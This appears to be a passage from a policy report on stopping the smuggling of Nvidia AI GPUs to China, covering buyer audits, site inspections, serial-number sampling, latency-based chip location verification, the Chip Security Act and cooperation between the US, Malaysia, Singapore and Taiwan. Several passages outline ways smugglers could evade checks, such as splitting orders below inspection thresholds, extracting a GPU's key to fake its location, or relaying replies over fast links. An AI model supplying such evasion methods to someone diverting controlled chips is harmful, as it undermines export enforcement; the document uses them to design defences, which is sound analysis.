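Space and power are harder to fake if the seller asks the landlord and the power company directly. But a buyer can use the same building to justify several orders. Aperia allegedly bought servers from Dell, Supermicro and Asus. A buyer with 2 megawatts to spare, enough for about 140 servers, could show the same genuine lease to all three companies, and together they could ship more than 400. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for all three companies, so it could add up the orders if they told it who the buyers were.

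Since November 2026 a server maker also has to ask about a data centre's tenants. The best evidence is in the cloud company's billing records and in the logs that show which customer used which GPUs. Avellar and Grunewald describe an audit that turns these into an amount of computing for each customer:

operations = peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds × number of GPUs

A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days and achieves 40 percent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers performs about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the amount that the January 2025 rule singled out. The November 2026 limit applies to the capacity available at one time, so an auditor would have to check the number of GPUs as well as the total number of operations. A customer could also spread its work over several cloud companies. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the companies share information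 about suspicious patterns, as banks do to detect fraud.

Cloud companies have a legitimate reason to resist sharing their logs with Nvidia, which runs its own cloud business and would see their customers' names. An independent auditor could examine the logs and give the seller only the result. BIS has no system for accrediting such auditors, although Avellar and Grunewald recommend one. BIS should also choose the auditor for each job, because the Supermicro indictment describes a "friendly" auditor who helped get a hold on shipments lifted.

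### After delivery

Taiwanese prosecutors in the Keelung case say Nvidia and Supermicro required a site visit for orders of eight or more servers. At $400,000 a server, the smallest such order is worth $3.2 million. A $20,000 visit would add about 0.6 percent to the price, which a seller can easily afford.

A buyer could avoid a site visit by ordering seven servers at a time. Four such orders for B300 servers would total 28 servers, enough to exceed the 12 million TPP limit in the November 2026 rule. Chipmakers and server makers could prevent this by counting everything a customer has bought over a year, from any server maker. They also need to visit the site again after delivery, because an earlier visit can't confirm that the servers are there.

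On the second visit, the inspector should bring a list of the serial numbers sold to that customer and ask to see a few chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one missing GPU is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number checked)

If a cloud company has sent a third of its GPUs to China, checking six gives a 91 percent chance of finding at least one missing, and checking ten gives 98 percent. If only 5 percent are missing, the inspector needs to check 45 for a 90 percent chance. This works only if the inspector picks the GPUs from the seller's records, because the cloud company's own inventory would leave out the missing ones.

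The dummy servers in the Supermicro case showed that checking serial numbers on labels is not enough. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the labels first and then verifying a running GPU's identity using the cryptographic key inside it. They rate site visits as highly effective but would reserve them for risky exports because of the cost.

A video inspection is cheaper than a visit in person. Staff at the data centre carry a camera and follow an auditor's instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code the auditor has just given them. Unexpected requests make it harder to use old footage, but software can now generate convincing video in real time, so Avellar and Grunewald rate video inspections below visits.

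Under their most unusual proposal, BIS would choose a GPU's serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a US embassy or consulate, which would inspect and return it. They rate this as highly effective. That seems generous, because a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a smuggler could bring a chip back in time. Repeated requests would still inconvenience anyone who had to retrieve chips from China, as well as honest owners of 72-GPU racks, where several GPUs share a circuit board.

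Companies already keep warranty records, so searching them costs almost nothing. A claim from a country where the chips shouldn't be is a warning sign, and a lack of claims can be one too. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, the owner of 2,000 GPUs should need about nine replacements a year, and the chance of needing none would be roughly one in 8,000. An owner who never asks for replacements may have a stock of spare parts, or may no longer have the GPUs. Failure rates vary between sites, so a lack of claims doesn't prove the GPUs are gone, but it gives the seller a reason to visit.

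Software can accidentally reveal whose network a GPU is in. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 B300s in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Lava used an Nvidia monitoring tool that data centres sometimes leave open to the internet without a password. The firm could not tell where the chips physically were, and Chinese telecoms companies also have equipment abroad, so the finding is better evidence of who was running the GPUs than of whether they were in China.

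### Nvidia's new compliance structure

Nvidia's board set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee five days after Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026. Suzanne Nora Johnson, a former vice chair of Goldman Sachs, leads it. The committee has two other directors and will meet at least once a quarter, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA establishes export control committee following Jensen Huang resignation*. Nvidia did not answer when Engadget asked whether the committee could stop a sale that compliance staff had flagged. Quarterly meetings are too slow to stop such a sale, since smugglers can move a large order within weeks.

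A week after Huang's return, on 30 November, Nvidia announced that it is also looking for a chief compliance officer and that a new vice president will lead a team assessing the national security risks of its products and customers, according to Singh's *Nvidia is hiring compliance team as Huang prepares to face US lawmakers*. Nvidia already had a chief security officer, Saša Zdjelar, and has only changed his reporting line, according to Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*, although some reports count his post as a third new one.

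Nvidia's new compliance chief will report to CEO Jensen Huang and the full board. The company had earlier planned for the officer to report through a board committee. Adrian Balfour, who runs an advisory firm, says in The Straits Times' *Nvidia puts new compliance chief under CEO Jensen Huang, raising governance concerns* that this arrangement is normal and that the important question is who can hire and fire the officer and set their pay. John Busenbark, a management professor at Notre Dame, expects the job to be "more ceremonial than substantive".

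Supermicro's experience supports Balfour's point, because colleagues with an interest in the sales allegedly worked to lift the compliance holds on Company-1. A compliance chief at Nvidia will need the power to stop a delivery and enough independence to do so without losing the job.

The old arrangement seems to have left responsibility unclear. After two days of closed interviews in early December, Representative Gregory Meeks said Nvidia "had no real person in charge" of export controls. According to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia's export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026), Huang had named the general counsel, Tim Teter, as the person in charge, but Teter said he wasn't really. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Teter knew in detail about Nvidia's customers and their ties to the Chinese government. If Meeks and Mast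 are both right, Nvidia had much of the information but nobody responsible for acting on it.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia also promised on 30 November to require AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States, often called neoclouds, to verify the identity and location of their GPUs for BIS audits. They will have to do this with Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's software for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. Nvidia says it will also continue to check hardware at customers' sites.

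An operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends Nvidia data on temperature, power use, faults and how busy the GPUs are. Once a day, or on request, a GPU also signs measurements of its software with a key stored on the chip, and Nvidia compares them with the expected values. This process, called attestation, shows that the GPU is genuine and that nobody has altered its basic software. The service is free, and outsiders can inspect the agent's code.

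Proving a GPU's location takes a further step. When Nvidia first described the tool in December 2025, an official said it would estimate location from how long messages took to reach Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia's description of the released product focuses on maintenance. In it, Nvidia says users can group GPUs by site but does not explain how the software confirms that a GPU is at that site.

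The Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000 by November 2025. In October 2026, an Nvidia spokesperson said "tens of millions" of GPUs were in service in approved countries, so the software covers well under 1 percent of them.

The new requirement will raise that number but leaves gaps. It does not apply to a trading company that says it will install servers for its own use, as Flying Tiger did in Taiwan. Attestation works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, but many known smuggling cases involve A100s, H100s and H200s. Researchers have tested location checks on H100s, so Fleet Intelligence may not support them because of a product decision rather than a technical barrier.

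The operator also controls the agent. When Fleet Intelligence was optional, Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, considered it unlikely to stop much smuggling because operators could decline to use it. Some operators can now expect a consequence if they decline, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not said what it would be. Nvidia could make the requirement effective by refusing new GPUs and repairs to any operator whose existing GPUs stop reporting.

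### Warning signs and who pays for ignoring them

Nvidia's critics in Congress say it overlooked warnings because the sales were profitable. In June 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that recent criminal cases "raise serious questions about NVIDIA's compliance practices" (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Probes NVIDIA's Compliance With Export Control Laws and Regulations*, 2026). At the December hearing, the Senate Banking Committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

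Nvidia replies that it obeys the law. Huang described a "very complicated and very vast" supply chain with "all sorts of leakages", according to Business Today. In effect, he argued that no company can stop smuggling alone. An Nvidia spokesperson also said that diversion in recent court cases involved less than 0.5% of controlled products. But court cases include only the smuggling that investigators found, so this figure is a minimum.

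Nvidia may well have broken no law, because it is generally liable for a reseller's diversion only if it knew or chose not to know. It is harder to say whether Megaspeed's sudden wealth, obscure owner and unopened boxes should have led Nvidia to stop supplying it sooner. Huang knew of a federal investigation at least five months before Nvidia stopped. Dell stopped selling to Aperia in the same month as the police raids in Singapore, so its decision is also weak evidence that a seller's own checks work.

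Huang is right that Nvidia can't watch every resale. But Nvidia is the only company that supplies all the server makers, and it can decide which of their customers receive its GPUs. This gives it more power than any other company in the chain to make the server makers share information.

Nvidia has conflicting commercial interests. Two direct customers provided 36 percent of its revenue in the year to January 2026. A company that depends so heavily on two customers wants new buyers, and Megaspeed was a valuable alternative. ChinaTalk's podcast discussion *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* attributes Nvidia's interest in Asian cloud companies partly to its fear of depending on a few large customers.

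When GPUs are scarce, Nvidia loses little by turning down a doubtful order, because somebody else will buy the same chips. But the salesperson loses a bonus and the server maker loses a customer. A server maker that asks for a list of tenants may also lose the order to a rival that doesn't ask. Nvidia could remove that disadvantage by requiring the same checks from all server makers.

Honest buyers want fast deliveries and privacy for their customers. They are more likely to accept inspections if the results help them get a US licence quickly.

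Penalties would give sellers more reason to be careful. The ChinaTalk discussion argues that export controls need a case like that of BNP Paribas, the French bank that paid nearly $9 billion in 2014 for violating US sanctions. Nvidia has so far paid nothing over diverted chips. But if the reports of its November halt are right, it has lost business by stopping deliveries to four countries where most of its customers probably broke no rules.

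### Locating a GPU by its response time

Checking location by response time relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. Each modern data-centre GPU holds a secret key that identifies it. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the GPU a random number. The GPU signs the number with its key and sends it back. The server then checks the signature and measures the round-trip time.

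Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. Since the signal has to travel both ways:

maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose the landmark server is in Singapore. The table gives approximate straight-line distances and the fastest possible replies over fibre.

| Location of the GPU | Distance from Singapore | Fastest possible reply |
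|---|---|---|
| Southern Johor | 50 km | 0.5 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | 315 km | 3.2 ms |
| Bangkok | 1,430 km | 14.3 ms |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms |

Real replies take longer than the theoretical minimum because cables are not straight and every router and computer on the way adds a delay. If a GPU that is supposed to be in Johor replies to a server in Singapore in 4 milliseconds, it must be within 400 kilometres of Singapore. That rules out Shenzhen but not Kuala Lumpur or a nearby Indonesian island, so one server is not enough to show which country the GPU is in.

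A reply in 40 milliseconds would prove very little, because the GPU could be in Shenzhen or in Johor with a slow connection. An operator can also delay a reply on purpose, so a slow reply neither clears a GPU nor shows that it was smuggled. The useful rule is to require a fast reply and investigate any GPU that doesn't send one.

The verifier has to choose a cut-off that GPUs at their declared location will usually meet. In Johor, 10 milliseconds would work well. It leaves plenty of time for ordinary delays, and a GPU in Shenzhen could not meet it. Even if a smuggler used radio links, which carry signals at nearly the full speed of light, the round trip would take about 17 milliseconds.

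The same cut-off would fail in Taiwan or northern Vietnam because Fuzhou, on the Chinese coast, is only about 250 kilometres from Taipei, and Nanning is about 330 kilometres from Hanoi. A verifier would need a reply within roughly 2.5 milliseconds to rule out Fuzhou and 3.3 milliseconds to rule out Nanning, and delays on an ordinary network can easily exceed that. Several landmark servers close to the data centres would help.

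Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run a network of servers. The annual cost is about the price of one to four of the Blackwell racks that Megaspeed imported. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also found response-time checks more cost-effective than physical inspections, and recommends combining them with a few visits.

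### What response times cannot show

A GPU can't reply while it is switched off. Servers may sit in boxes for months, when they are easiest to ship elsewhere. The servers in unopened boxes at Megaspeed's site in Johor would have sent no signal. If BIS or Nvidia kept a register of every GPU sold and set a date by which each must report, a missed date would be a reason for an inspection.

Smugglers could also attack the method. If they extract a GPU's key, they can put it in a cheap computer in Johor that answers for the GPU while the GPU runs in China. They could take over a landmark server and falsify its measurements. A fast private fibre line can also make a distant GPU look closer if the cut-off is too generous. These attacks take skill and money, so they would be harder for the front companies in Texas and Florida than for a large organisation with state support.

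Even a perfect location check can't identify who is using a chip remotely. A GPU in Johor responds in the same time whether a Malaysian bank or Alibaba is renting it. Identifying the renter requires access to customer records.

### Other designs from 2026

Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* addresses the problem of stolen keys by identifying each GPU from small physical differences in how its hardware behaves, which a smuggler could not copy as easily as a key. In small tests, the method recognised the same GPU with up to 100 percent accuracy. Telling millions of similar GPUs apart would be much harder. The fingerprint only identifies the GPU, so the verifier would still have to measure the response time to estimate its location.

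Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, use a mobile network to reduce the uncertainty in that measurement. An ordinary reply passes through the server's operating system, its network card and the internet, each of which adds a variable delay. In their design, the GPU's package contains a radio and its own security circuits, and every approved data centre has a private 5G base station run by a licensed telecoms company. The GPU answers through the base station, so the reply never passes through the owner's computers.

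The amount of variation determines how well a smuggler can hide. The verifier has to accept almost all honest replies, including slow ones. A smuggler whose connection is faster than the slowest honest one can use the difference to relay the messages over a longer distance:

hidden distance in kilometres = 100 × (slowest accepted reply − fastest honest reply, in milliseconds)

In simulations with a low-delay type of 5G, the difference was 2.6 milliseconds, which would hide about 260 kilometres, and the verifier rejected every attempt to relay messages from 300 kilometres away. With ordinary 5G, it rejected every attempt only when the messages were relayed from 2,000 kilometres away. Against a smuggler 3,000 kilometres away, the verifying computer could be up to 1,410 kilometres from the GPU, compared with at most 619 for PowerCATS, an earlier proposal that sends timing signals through power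 lines.

This precision would be most valuable in places like Taiwan and northern Vietnam. In Johor, an ordinary internet connection is already enough to rule out that a chip is in Shenzhen. The mobile design needs new GPUs and a base station at every site, so it cannot work for hardware already in use. The simulation covered a single device on an idle network, but in a real data centre thousands of GPUs may share a base station.

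| Method | What it needs | Evidence so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time over the internet | A software update and landmark servers | Prototype on H100s | Variable delays; stolen keys |
| Hardware fingerprints | A measurement of each GPU to compare with later | Small-scale tests | Unproven with large numbers of GPUs |
| Response time over 5G | New GPUs and private base stations | Simulation | Slow and expensive to introduce |
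| Random return of GPUs | A register and secure storage at US missions | Untried for export controls | A smuggler may have time to fly a GPU back |

Satellite positioning seems simpler but is easier to fake than response times, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study of the subject. Response times are less precise, but in most cases they are good enough to show that a GPU is outside China.

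Unlike the other designs, the mobile design can stop a GPU from working. After each successful check, the GPU may run for a limited period, which the paper calls a lease. If it fails the next check or loses its radio link, it stops computing when the lease ends and starts again once it passes a check. Compliant GPUs would fail about one check in a thousand, so the verifier raises an alarm only after nine failures in a thousand checks.

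### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs to keep them out of* reports that the bill's original text gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan also called for the government to explore location verification, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

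Chipmakers would also have to report credible signs of diversion to the government, and the Commerce Department would study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft excluded consumer hardware and did not require a way to switch chips off remotely.

The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March. House and Senate leaders then agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, and Tim Scott gave the last necessary approval on 3 December, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to*. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for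 half a century, so the act has a good chance of becoming law. If it becomes law at the end of December with the original deadline, the requirement would start by about the end of June 2027.

The bill's effect depends on what counts as verification. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, reports that the bill accepts site inspections and sworn statements as well as signals from the chip. Sworn statements would add little, because a buyer who forges an end-user statement can also lie in a sworn statement. The Commerce Department should require signals wherever the hardware can provide them.

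The original wording also applied only when a chip was about to move. A GPU already installed in Malaysia would need location verification if its owner wanted to sell it, but a smuggler who ignored the licence requirement would also ignore the verification requirement.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements new, untested and possibly unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, but never put this in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says Nvidia has called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". The fund also objects to trade groups' demand that the technology first be validated on a global scale, arguing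 that nobody can do that without deploying it.

Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence weakens the industry's argument that tracking is unworkable. The argument is more convincing for chipmakers with fewer resources and for older GPUs.

Security is a more serious concern. Any new function on a chip gives attackers something else to exploit, and a list of where the world's AI chips are would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The draft bill tried to address the first risk by requiring the Commerce Secretary to ensure that the required technology does not create weaknesses attackers could exploit. The second risk depends on who keeps the records and how well they protect them.

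The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that a response-time check can confirm a location without sending any other data about the user. This is true of the basic method, which transmits only a random number and a signature. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including how hard each GPU is working, so a cloud company worried about its secrets has more reason to object to that product than to the bill.

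Foreign buyers may distrust American tracking whatever the engineers promise. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over claims that its H20 chips could reveal their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia denies that its chips have backdoors. The Malaysian or Indian government could reasonably ask whether they do before building public services on American hardware.

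A tool that only reports a GPU's location is easier to justify than one that can stop it from working. Neither Fleet Intelligence nor the Chip Security Act would let the United States disable a smuggled chip. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027, under which advanced processors would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. This would make smuggled GPUs far less useful, but foreign customers would have reason to fear that Washington could shut down their data centres in a political dispute.

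## What governments could do together

A location check can show BIS that a server has left Johor, but only Malaysian officers can stop it at the airport. Malaysia's permit law allows them to do this, but no treaty in force requires it. The chip controls are US rules that go beyond the Wassenaar Arrangement. Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Vietnam do not belong to the arrangement. India is a member, but each member decides for itself which exports to allow.

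The costs and benefits also fall on different countries. The United States wants to limit China's computing power, while Malaysia and Singapore earn money from hosting it. Fitch Ratings analysts expect data-centre investment across Asia-Pacific to "slow and become more selective" under the new controls, according to The Korea Times' *Singapore 'engaging' with local firms over US chip restrictions* (2026). Even a scandal about one customer can be expensive. YTL Power, which owns the data-centre business of one of Nvidia's Malaysian partners, lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion, within days in November 2026, The Straits Times reports. Investors were trying to work out how much business it did with Megaspeed.

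Both countries also lose if the smuggling continues, because Nvidia's reported halt to deliveries affects honest buyers too.

### Help between investigators

Investigators help each other case by case. Taiwan's economy ministry said on 6 December that it was working with US authorities on servers sent to China through third countries, according to The Straits Times. Malaysia's trade ministry says it is working "closely" with Singapore and the United States (The Korea Times, *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*, 2026), but Singapore complains that it got little American help. None of these governments has described a standing arrangement that sets out which records they must share or how quickly.

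Formal legal assistance, which supplies evidence for trials, is slow and usually available only when the conduct is a crime in both countries. Malaysia began to require a permit for re-exporting AI chips only in July 2025, so an American request about an earlier shipment would need to rest on another offense, such as a false customs declaration. The permit requirement helps Malaysian customs, and it also helps American prosecutors seek evidence about later shipments.

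BIS still needs the host government's consent for an end-use check, but since October 2022 it has treated that government's sustained refusal to cooperate as grounds for adding a company to the Entity List, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022). Because a company can be listed for its government's refusal, it has a reason to lobby for access.

### What Malaysia and Taiwan have promised

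Malaysia has made the broadest written commitment. President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* on 26 October 2025 (American Presidency Project, 2025). Article 5.2 requires Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" through its own regulatory process, and to cooperate with a view to restricting its nationals' dealings with firms on the Entity List. In return, the United States "may" consider this cooperation in its export licensing.

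The article does not require Malaysia to share customs data, admit inspectors or keep a record of who imports chips. It is also unclear whether "in force" covers controls adopted after the signing, such as the November 2026 rule. A separate clause on transshipment concerns goods that pass through Malaysia to avoid American import duties, so it does not cover chips bound for China.

The agreement is not in force. It takes effect 60 days after the two governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures, and Malaysia has not ratified it. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the law behind the original tariffs did not authorise them. Fulcrum's *Malaysia-US Agreement on Reciprocal Tariffs* reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, called the agreement "null and void" on 16 March but appeared to retreat the next day. RANE's *Kuala Lumpur Declares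 Trade Deal Null and Void* (2026) notes that neither side had given written notice of termination by then. In late November an economist cited in VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%* (2026) described the agreement as still unratified.

Fulcrum argues that the security articles did not depend on the tariff law and arguably remain intact. That is a good reason to think the court ruling did not cancel Article 5.2, but that provision cannot bind Malaysia until the agreement takes effect.

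Malaysia has nevertheless carried out part of it. Its chip permit dates from July 2025, three months before the signing, and The Sun's *Malaysia clarifies rare earth export terms with US under trade deal* links the permit to the trade negotiations.

Taiwan's February 2026 agreement with the United States contains a similar promise that goes further than Taiwan's existing export controls, according to Global Taiwan Institute's *What's in the New US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026). Taiwan's legislature had not approved the agreement by early July.

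### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, the US-led partnership on AI supply chains, began in December 2025 with seven countries, including Singapore. Its founding declaration is non-binding, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists 25 signatories by August 2026.

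On 15 November 2026 ten of the partners signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints in full. The signatories were Singapore, India, the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. NDTV's *Amid Nvidia Row, India Joins US Push To Secure AI Supply Chains* omits Singapore and says that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission expected to join the following week. Malaysia, Vietnam and Taiwan are not among the ten. Rai's *How Pax Silica can help India realise its semiconductor goals* says that Taiwan had earlier taken part in Pax Silica without signing.

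The signatories reaffirm "cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies. Because the policies are "respective," Singapore can sign without promising to enforce American chip controls. The United States has proposed five working groups under the declaration. One covers supply chain cooperation and another covers security and resilience, so either could take up smuggling, but none is specifically for export enforcement. NDTV reports that the groups will exchange information, but Malaysia, where much of the hardware goes, would not take part.

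India has promised little on enforcement beyond this. Its February 2026 trade framework with the United States had not become a final deal by 26 November, and Vietnam was still negotiating one, according to *Status of Asian nations' trade talks with Trump* (2026).

| Country | Trade deal with the United States | Signed the San Francisco Declaration? | Chips need a US licence because of the destination? |
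|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Signed February 2026; legislature had not approved it by early July | No | No |
| Singapore | Free trade agreement since 2004 | Yes | Yes, with an exception for US companies |
| Malaysia | Signed October 2025; not ratified | No | Yes, with the same exception |
| Vietnam | Under negotiation | No | Yes |
| India | Framework only | Yes | No |

Signing the San Francisco Declaration evidently does not give a country easier access to chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed in March that Pax Silica offered its partners American technology with no licensing requirements. But Singapore, a founding member, signed the declaration in the same week that BIS imposed a licence requirement on the country.

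### Six measures that would help

Several proposals would link records that governments and companies now keep separately. Some come from ministers or researchers, while others are based on failures in known cases and have no official sponsor.

| Measure | Who must act | Gap it would narrow | What the law lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to sellers' customer records | Nvidia, server makers, BIS | Importing countries don't know who buys AI servers | A duty on sellers to answer foreign regulators |
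| Pooled ownership data | Company registrars and police | A buyer hides its parent company | Rules for sending confidential records abroad |
| Matching permits | Trade ministries at both ends | A false end user passes the seller's checks | AI chip permits in Taiwan and Singapore; an import permit in Malaysia |
| Advance notice of shipments | Customs services | Officers don't know which cargo to open | An agreement to exchange declarations before departure |
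| Shared register of serial numbers | Nvidia, server makers, customs | Servers leave after delivery | A duty to report serial numbers and resales |
| Joint inspections | BIS and the host country's agencies | BIS can't enter, and the host lacks sales records | A power to inspect without suspicion of a local crime |

Malaysia has already asked Nvidia and the US government for customer records. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, wants American investigators to go further and work with Nvidia and all its customers to establish how many chips went to each data centre. He argues that the Megaspeed affair shows the risk of leaving enforcement to private companies.

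The records that governments would need to share already exist. According to The Straits Times, Nvidia limits its cloud partners' Chinese business to 49 percent of the services they offer, so it must have some way of measuring that share. Under the November 2026 rule, sellers are also expected to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, according to the National Law Review. BIS could start by giving each government the names of importers on its territory, the number of servers and their delivery addresses. It could leave out prices and tenants' names, which companies have the best reasons to protect. The Commerce Secretary would probably have to approve this, because US law keeps licence applications confidential unless the Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest.

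Ownership data would be harder to pool and less conclusive. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* recommends that BIS and Southeast Asian governments work together to identify purchases through third parties, but does not describe a mechanism. Police could answer specific questions about a buyer without copying whole ownership registers. In Megaspeed's case, however, the records would have shown only a Singaporean owner and a recent sale, which would have justified further questions but not proved Chinese control.

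Matching permits would guard better against forged end-user statements. Before Taiwan let a server leave, Malaysia would have to confirm that a named data centre was due to receive it. Western governments used a similar system of import certificates and delivery confirmations during the Cold War. Matching permits would also meet Washington's 2025 request, reported by Gao and Hawkins, that Malaysia make sure servers reach their intended data centres.

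The US–Malaysia agreement could make it harder for Malaysia to require import certificates. Under Article 2.1, Malaysia may not use import licences to restrict American goods, and any licence it can refuse must be transparent, non-discriminatory and not unduly burdensome. Malaysia could probably comply by granting a certificate to every importer whose data centre confirms the order. Washington could remove any doubt by agreeing in writing to exempt AI chips. Singapore would be harder to persuade because it rejects any duty to enforce another country's controls, but it could present the certificate as a check that traders are telling its own customs the truth.

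Advance notice needs less new law. Malaysia promised in Article 2.11 to make it easier to process customs papers before goods arrive, although that covers traders' filings, not exchanges between governments. The United States is planning "Pax Pass", which would verify cargo and speed up processing for Pax Silica partners that ship through Panama, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). A version for Taipei, Singapore and Kuala Lumpur would be more useful against chip smuggling. Neither Singapore nor Malaysia has diplomatic relations with Taiwan, so the customs services might have to work through trade offices instead of a treaty.

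Part of a serial-number register also exists already, in warranty databases. Reporters used one to identify Gigabyte as the maker of the rack in Shanghai. A customs officer could enter a number and learn only whether the machine could be legally exported, which would avoid showing several governments where the world's AI chips are. Someone would still have to open the box and read the number. Sellers would also have to report resales promptly, or the register would flag honest owners.

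In June 2025, BIS and Singaporean police checked Megaspeed together, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* (2026). But Singapore's police have no powers over servers in Johor, Malaysia. A better inspection would include Malaysian officers, who can enter the building, and use Singapore's export declarations and the seller's serial numbers. C4ADS calls for sustained coordination of this kind and for meaningful checks after the sale. If host governments object to American agents on their territory, their own officers could do the inspection using a list from BIS.

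### One invented shipment

Suppose a Singaporean company orders 64 B300 servers from a server maker in Taiwan for $32 million, or $500,000 each. It says it will install them in a data centre in Johor, but its lease there is forged, and a buyer in China has paid for everything.

Since November 2026, the server maker has needed a US licence for this sale. BIS would see the application, but most of the documents would come from the buyer. If all six measures were in place, officials would have several independent ways to check those documents.

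| Stage | What officials compare | What they find |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The buyer's name with ownership records in Singapore | A Singaporean owner, so nothing clearly wrong |
| Licence application | The end-user statement with the Johor data centre's own records | The data centre has no such tenant |
| Export from Taiwan | Serial numbers with the licence and import certificate | The licence and certificate are missing |

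Malaysia therefore first notices the false end user at the licence application, when it asks the data centre whether it expects 64 servers and has the roughly 900 kilowatts to run them. BIS can then refuse the licence before anything leaves Taiwan, and Singapore's police can investigate the buyer for lying to the server maker.

Suppose the data centre's manager is part of the scheme and confirms the order. The servers travel from Taiwan to Singapore and on to Malaysia with papers that match at every border. The power company might still notice that the site lacks the electricity to run them. If it doesn't, the next chance to detect the scheme is an inspection after delivery, when officers ask to see particular machines running. By then the servers may be gone. Malaysian customs could stop them at the airport on their way out if the exporter declared them honestly or an officer opened the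 boxes.

A genuine data centre would be even harder to catch. If it ran 50 of the servers and exported the other 14 under a false description, its lease, power supply and import records would all be in order. Inspectors would detect the exports only if they chose to check some of the missing 14. If all 64 servers stayed in Johor but a Chinese company rented them, their total TPP of about 27.6 million would be more than twice the limit for Chinese customers. Customs records would not show the rental, so only the data centre's rental records would reveal the breach.

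### Pressure or reward

The United States can press governments to adopt these measures or reward them for doing so. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that under the November 2026 rule, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions and additions to the Entity List.

Pressure seems to have worked on Malaysia once already. On 18 June 2025, its trade ministry said that servers with AI chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used to* (2025). Less than a month later, during tariff talks with Washington, Malaysia introduced the export permit. Tariffs probably contributed, but the timing doesn't prove they were the reason, since the Singaporean fraud case had also embarrassed Malaysia.

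Commitments made under pressure can weaken when the pressure eases. Johari called the trade agreement void less than a month after the Supreme Court ruling, but relied on it again in November, when Washington proposed new tariffs. "You promised us a 19% tariff rate," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia to seek 19% tariff ceiling in US talks until Q1 2027* (2026). Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026) reports that the United States has proposed tariffs of up to 18 percent over excess industrial capacity and could raise them to 25 percent if it finds Malaysia's commitments under the agreement unsatisfactory. Those commitments include Article 5.2, so Washington could use the talks to ask for further commitments on chips, even though the tariff inquiry is about something else.

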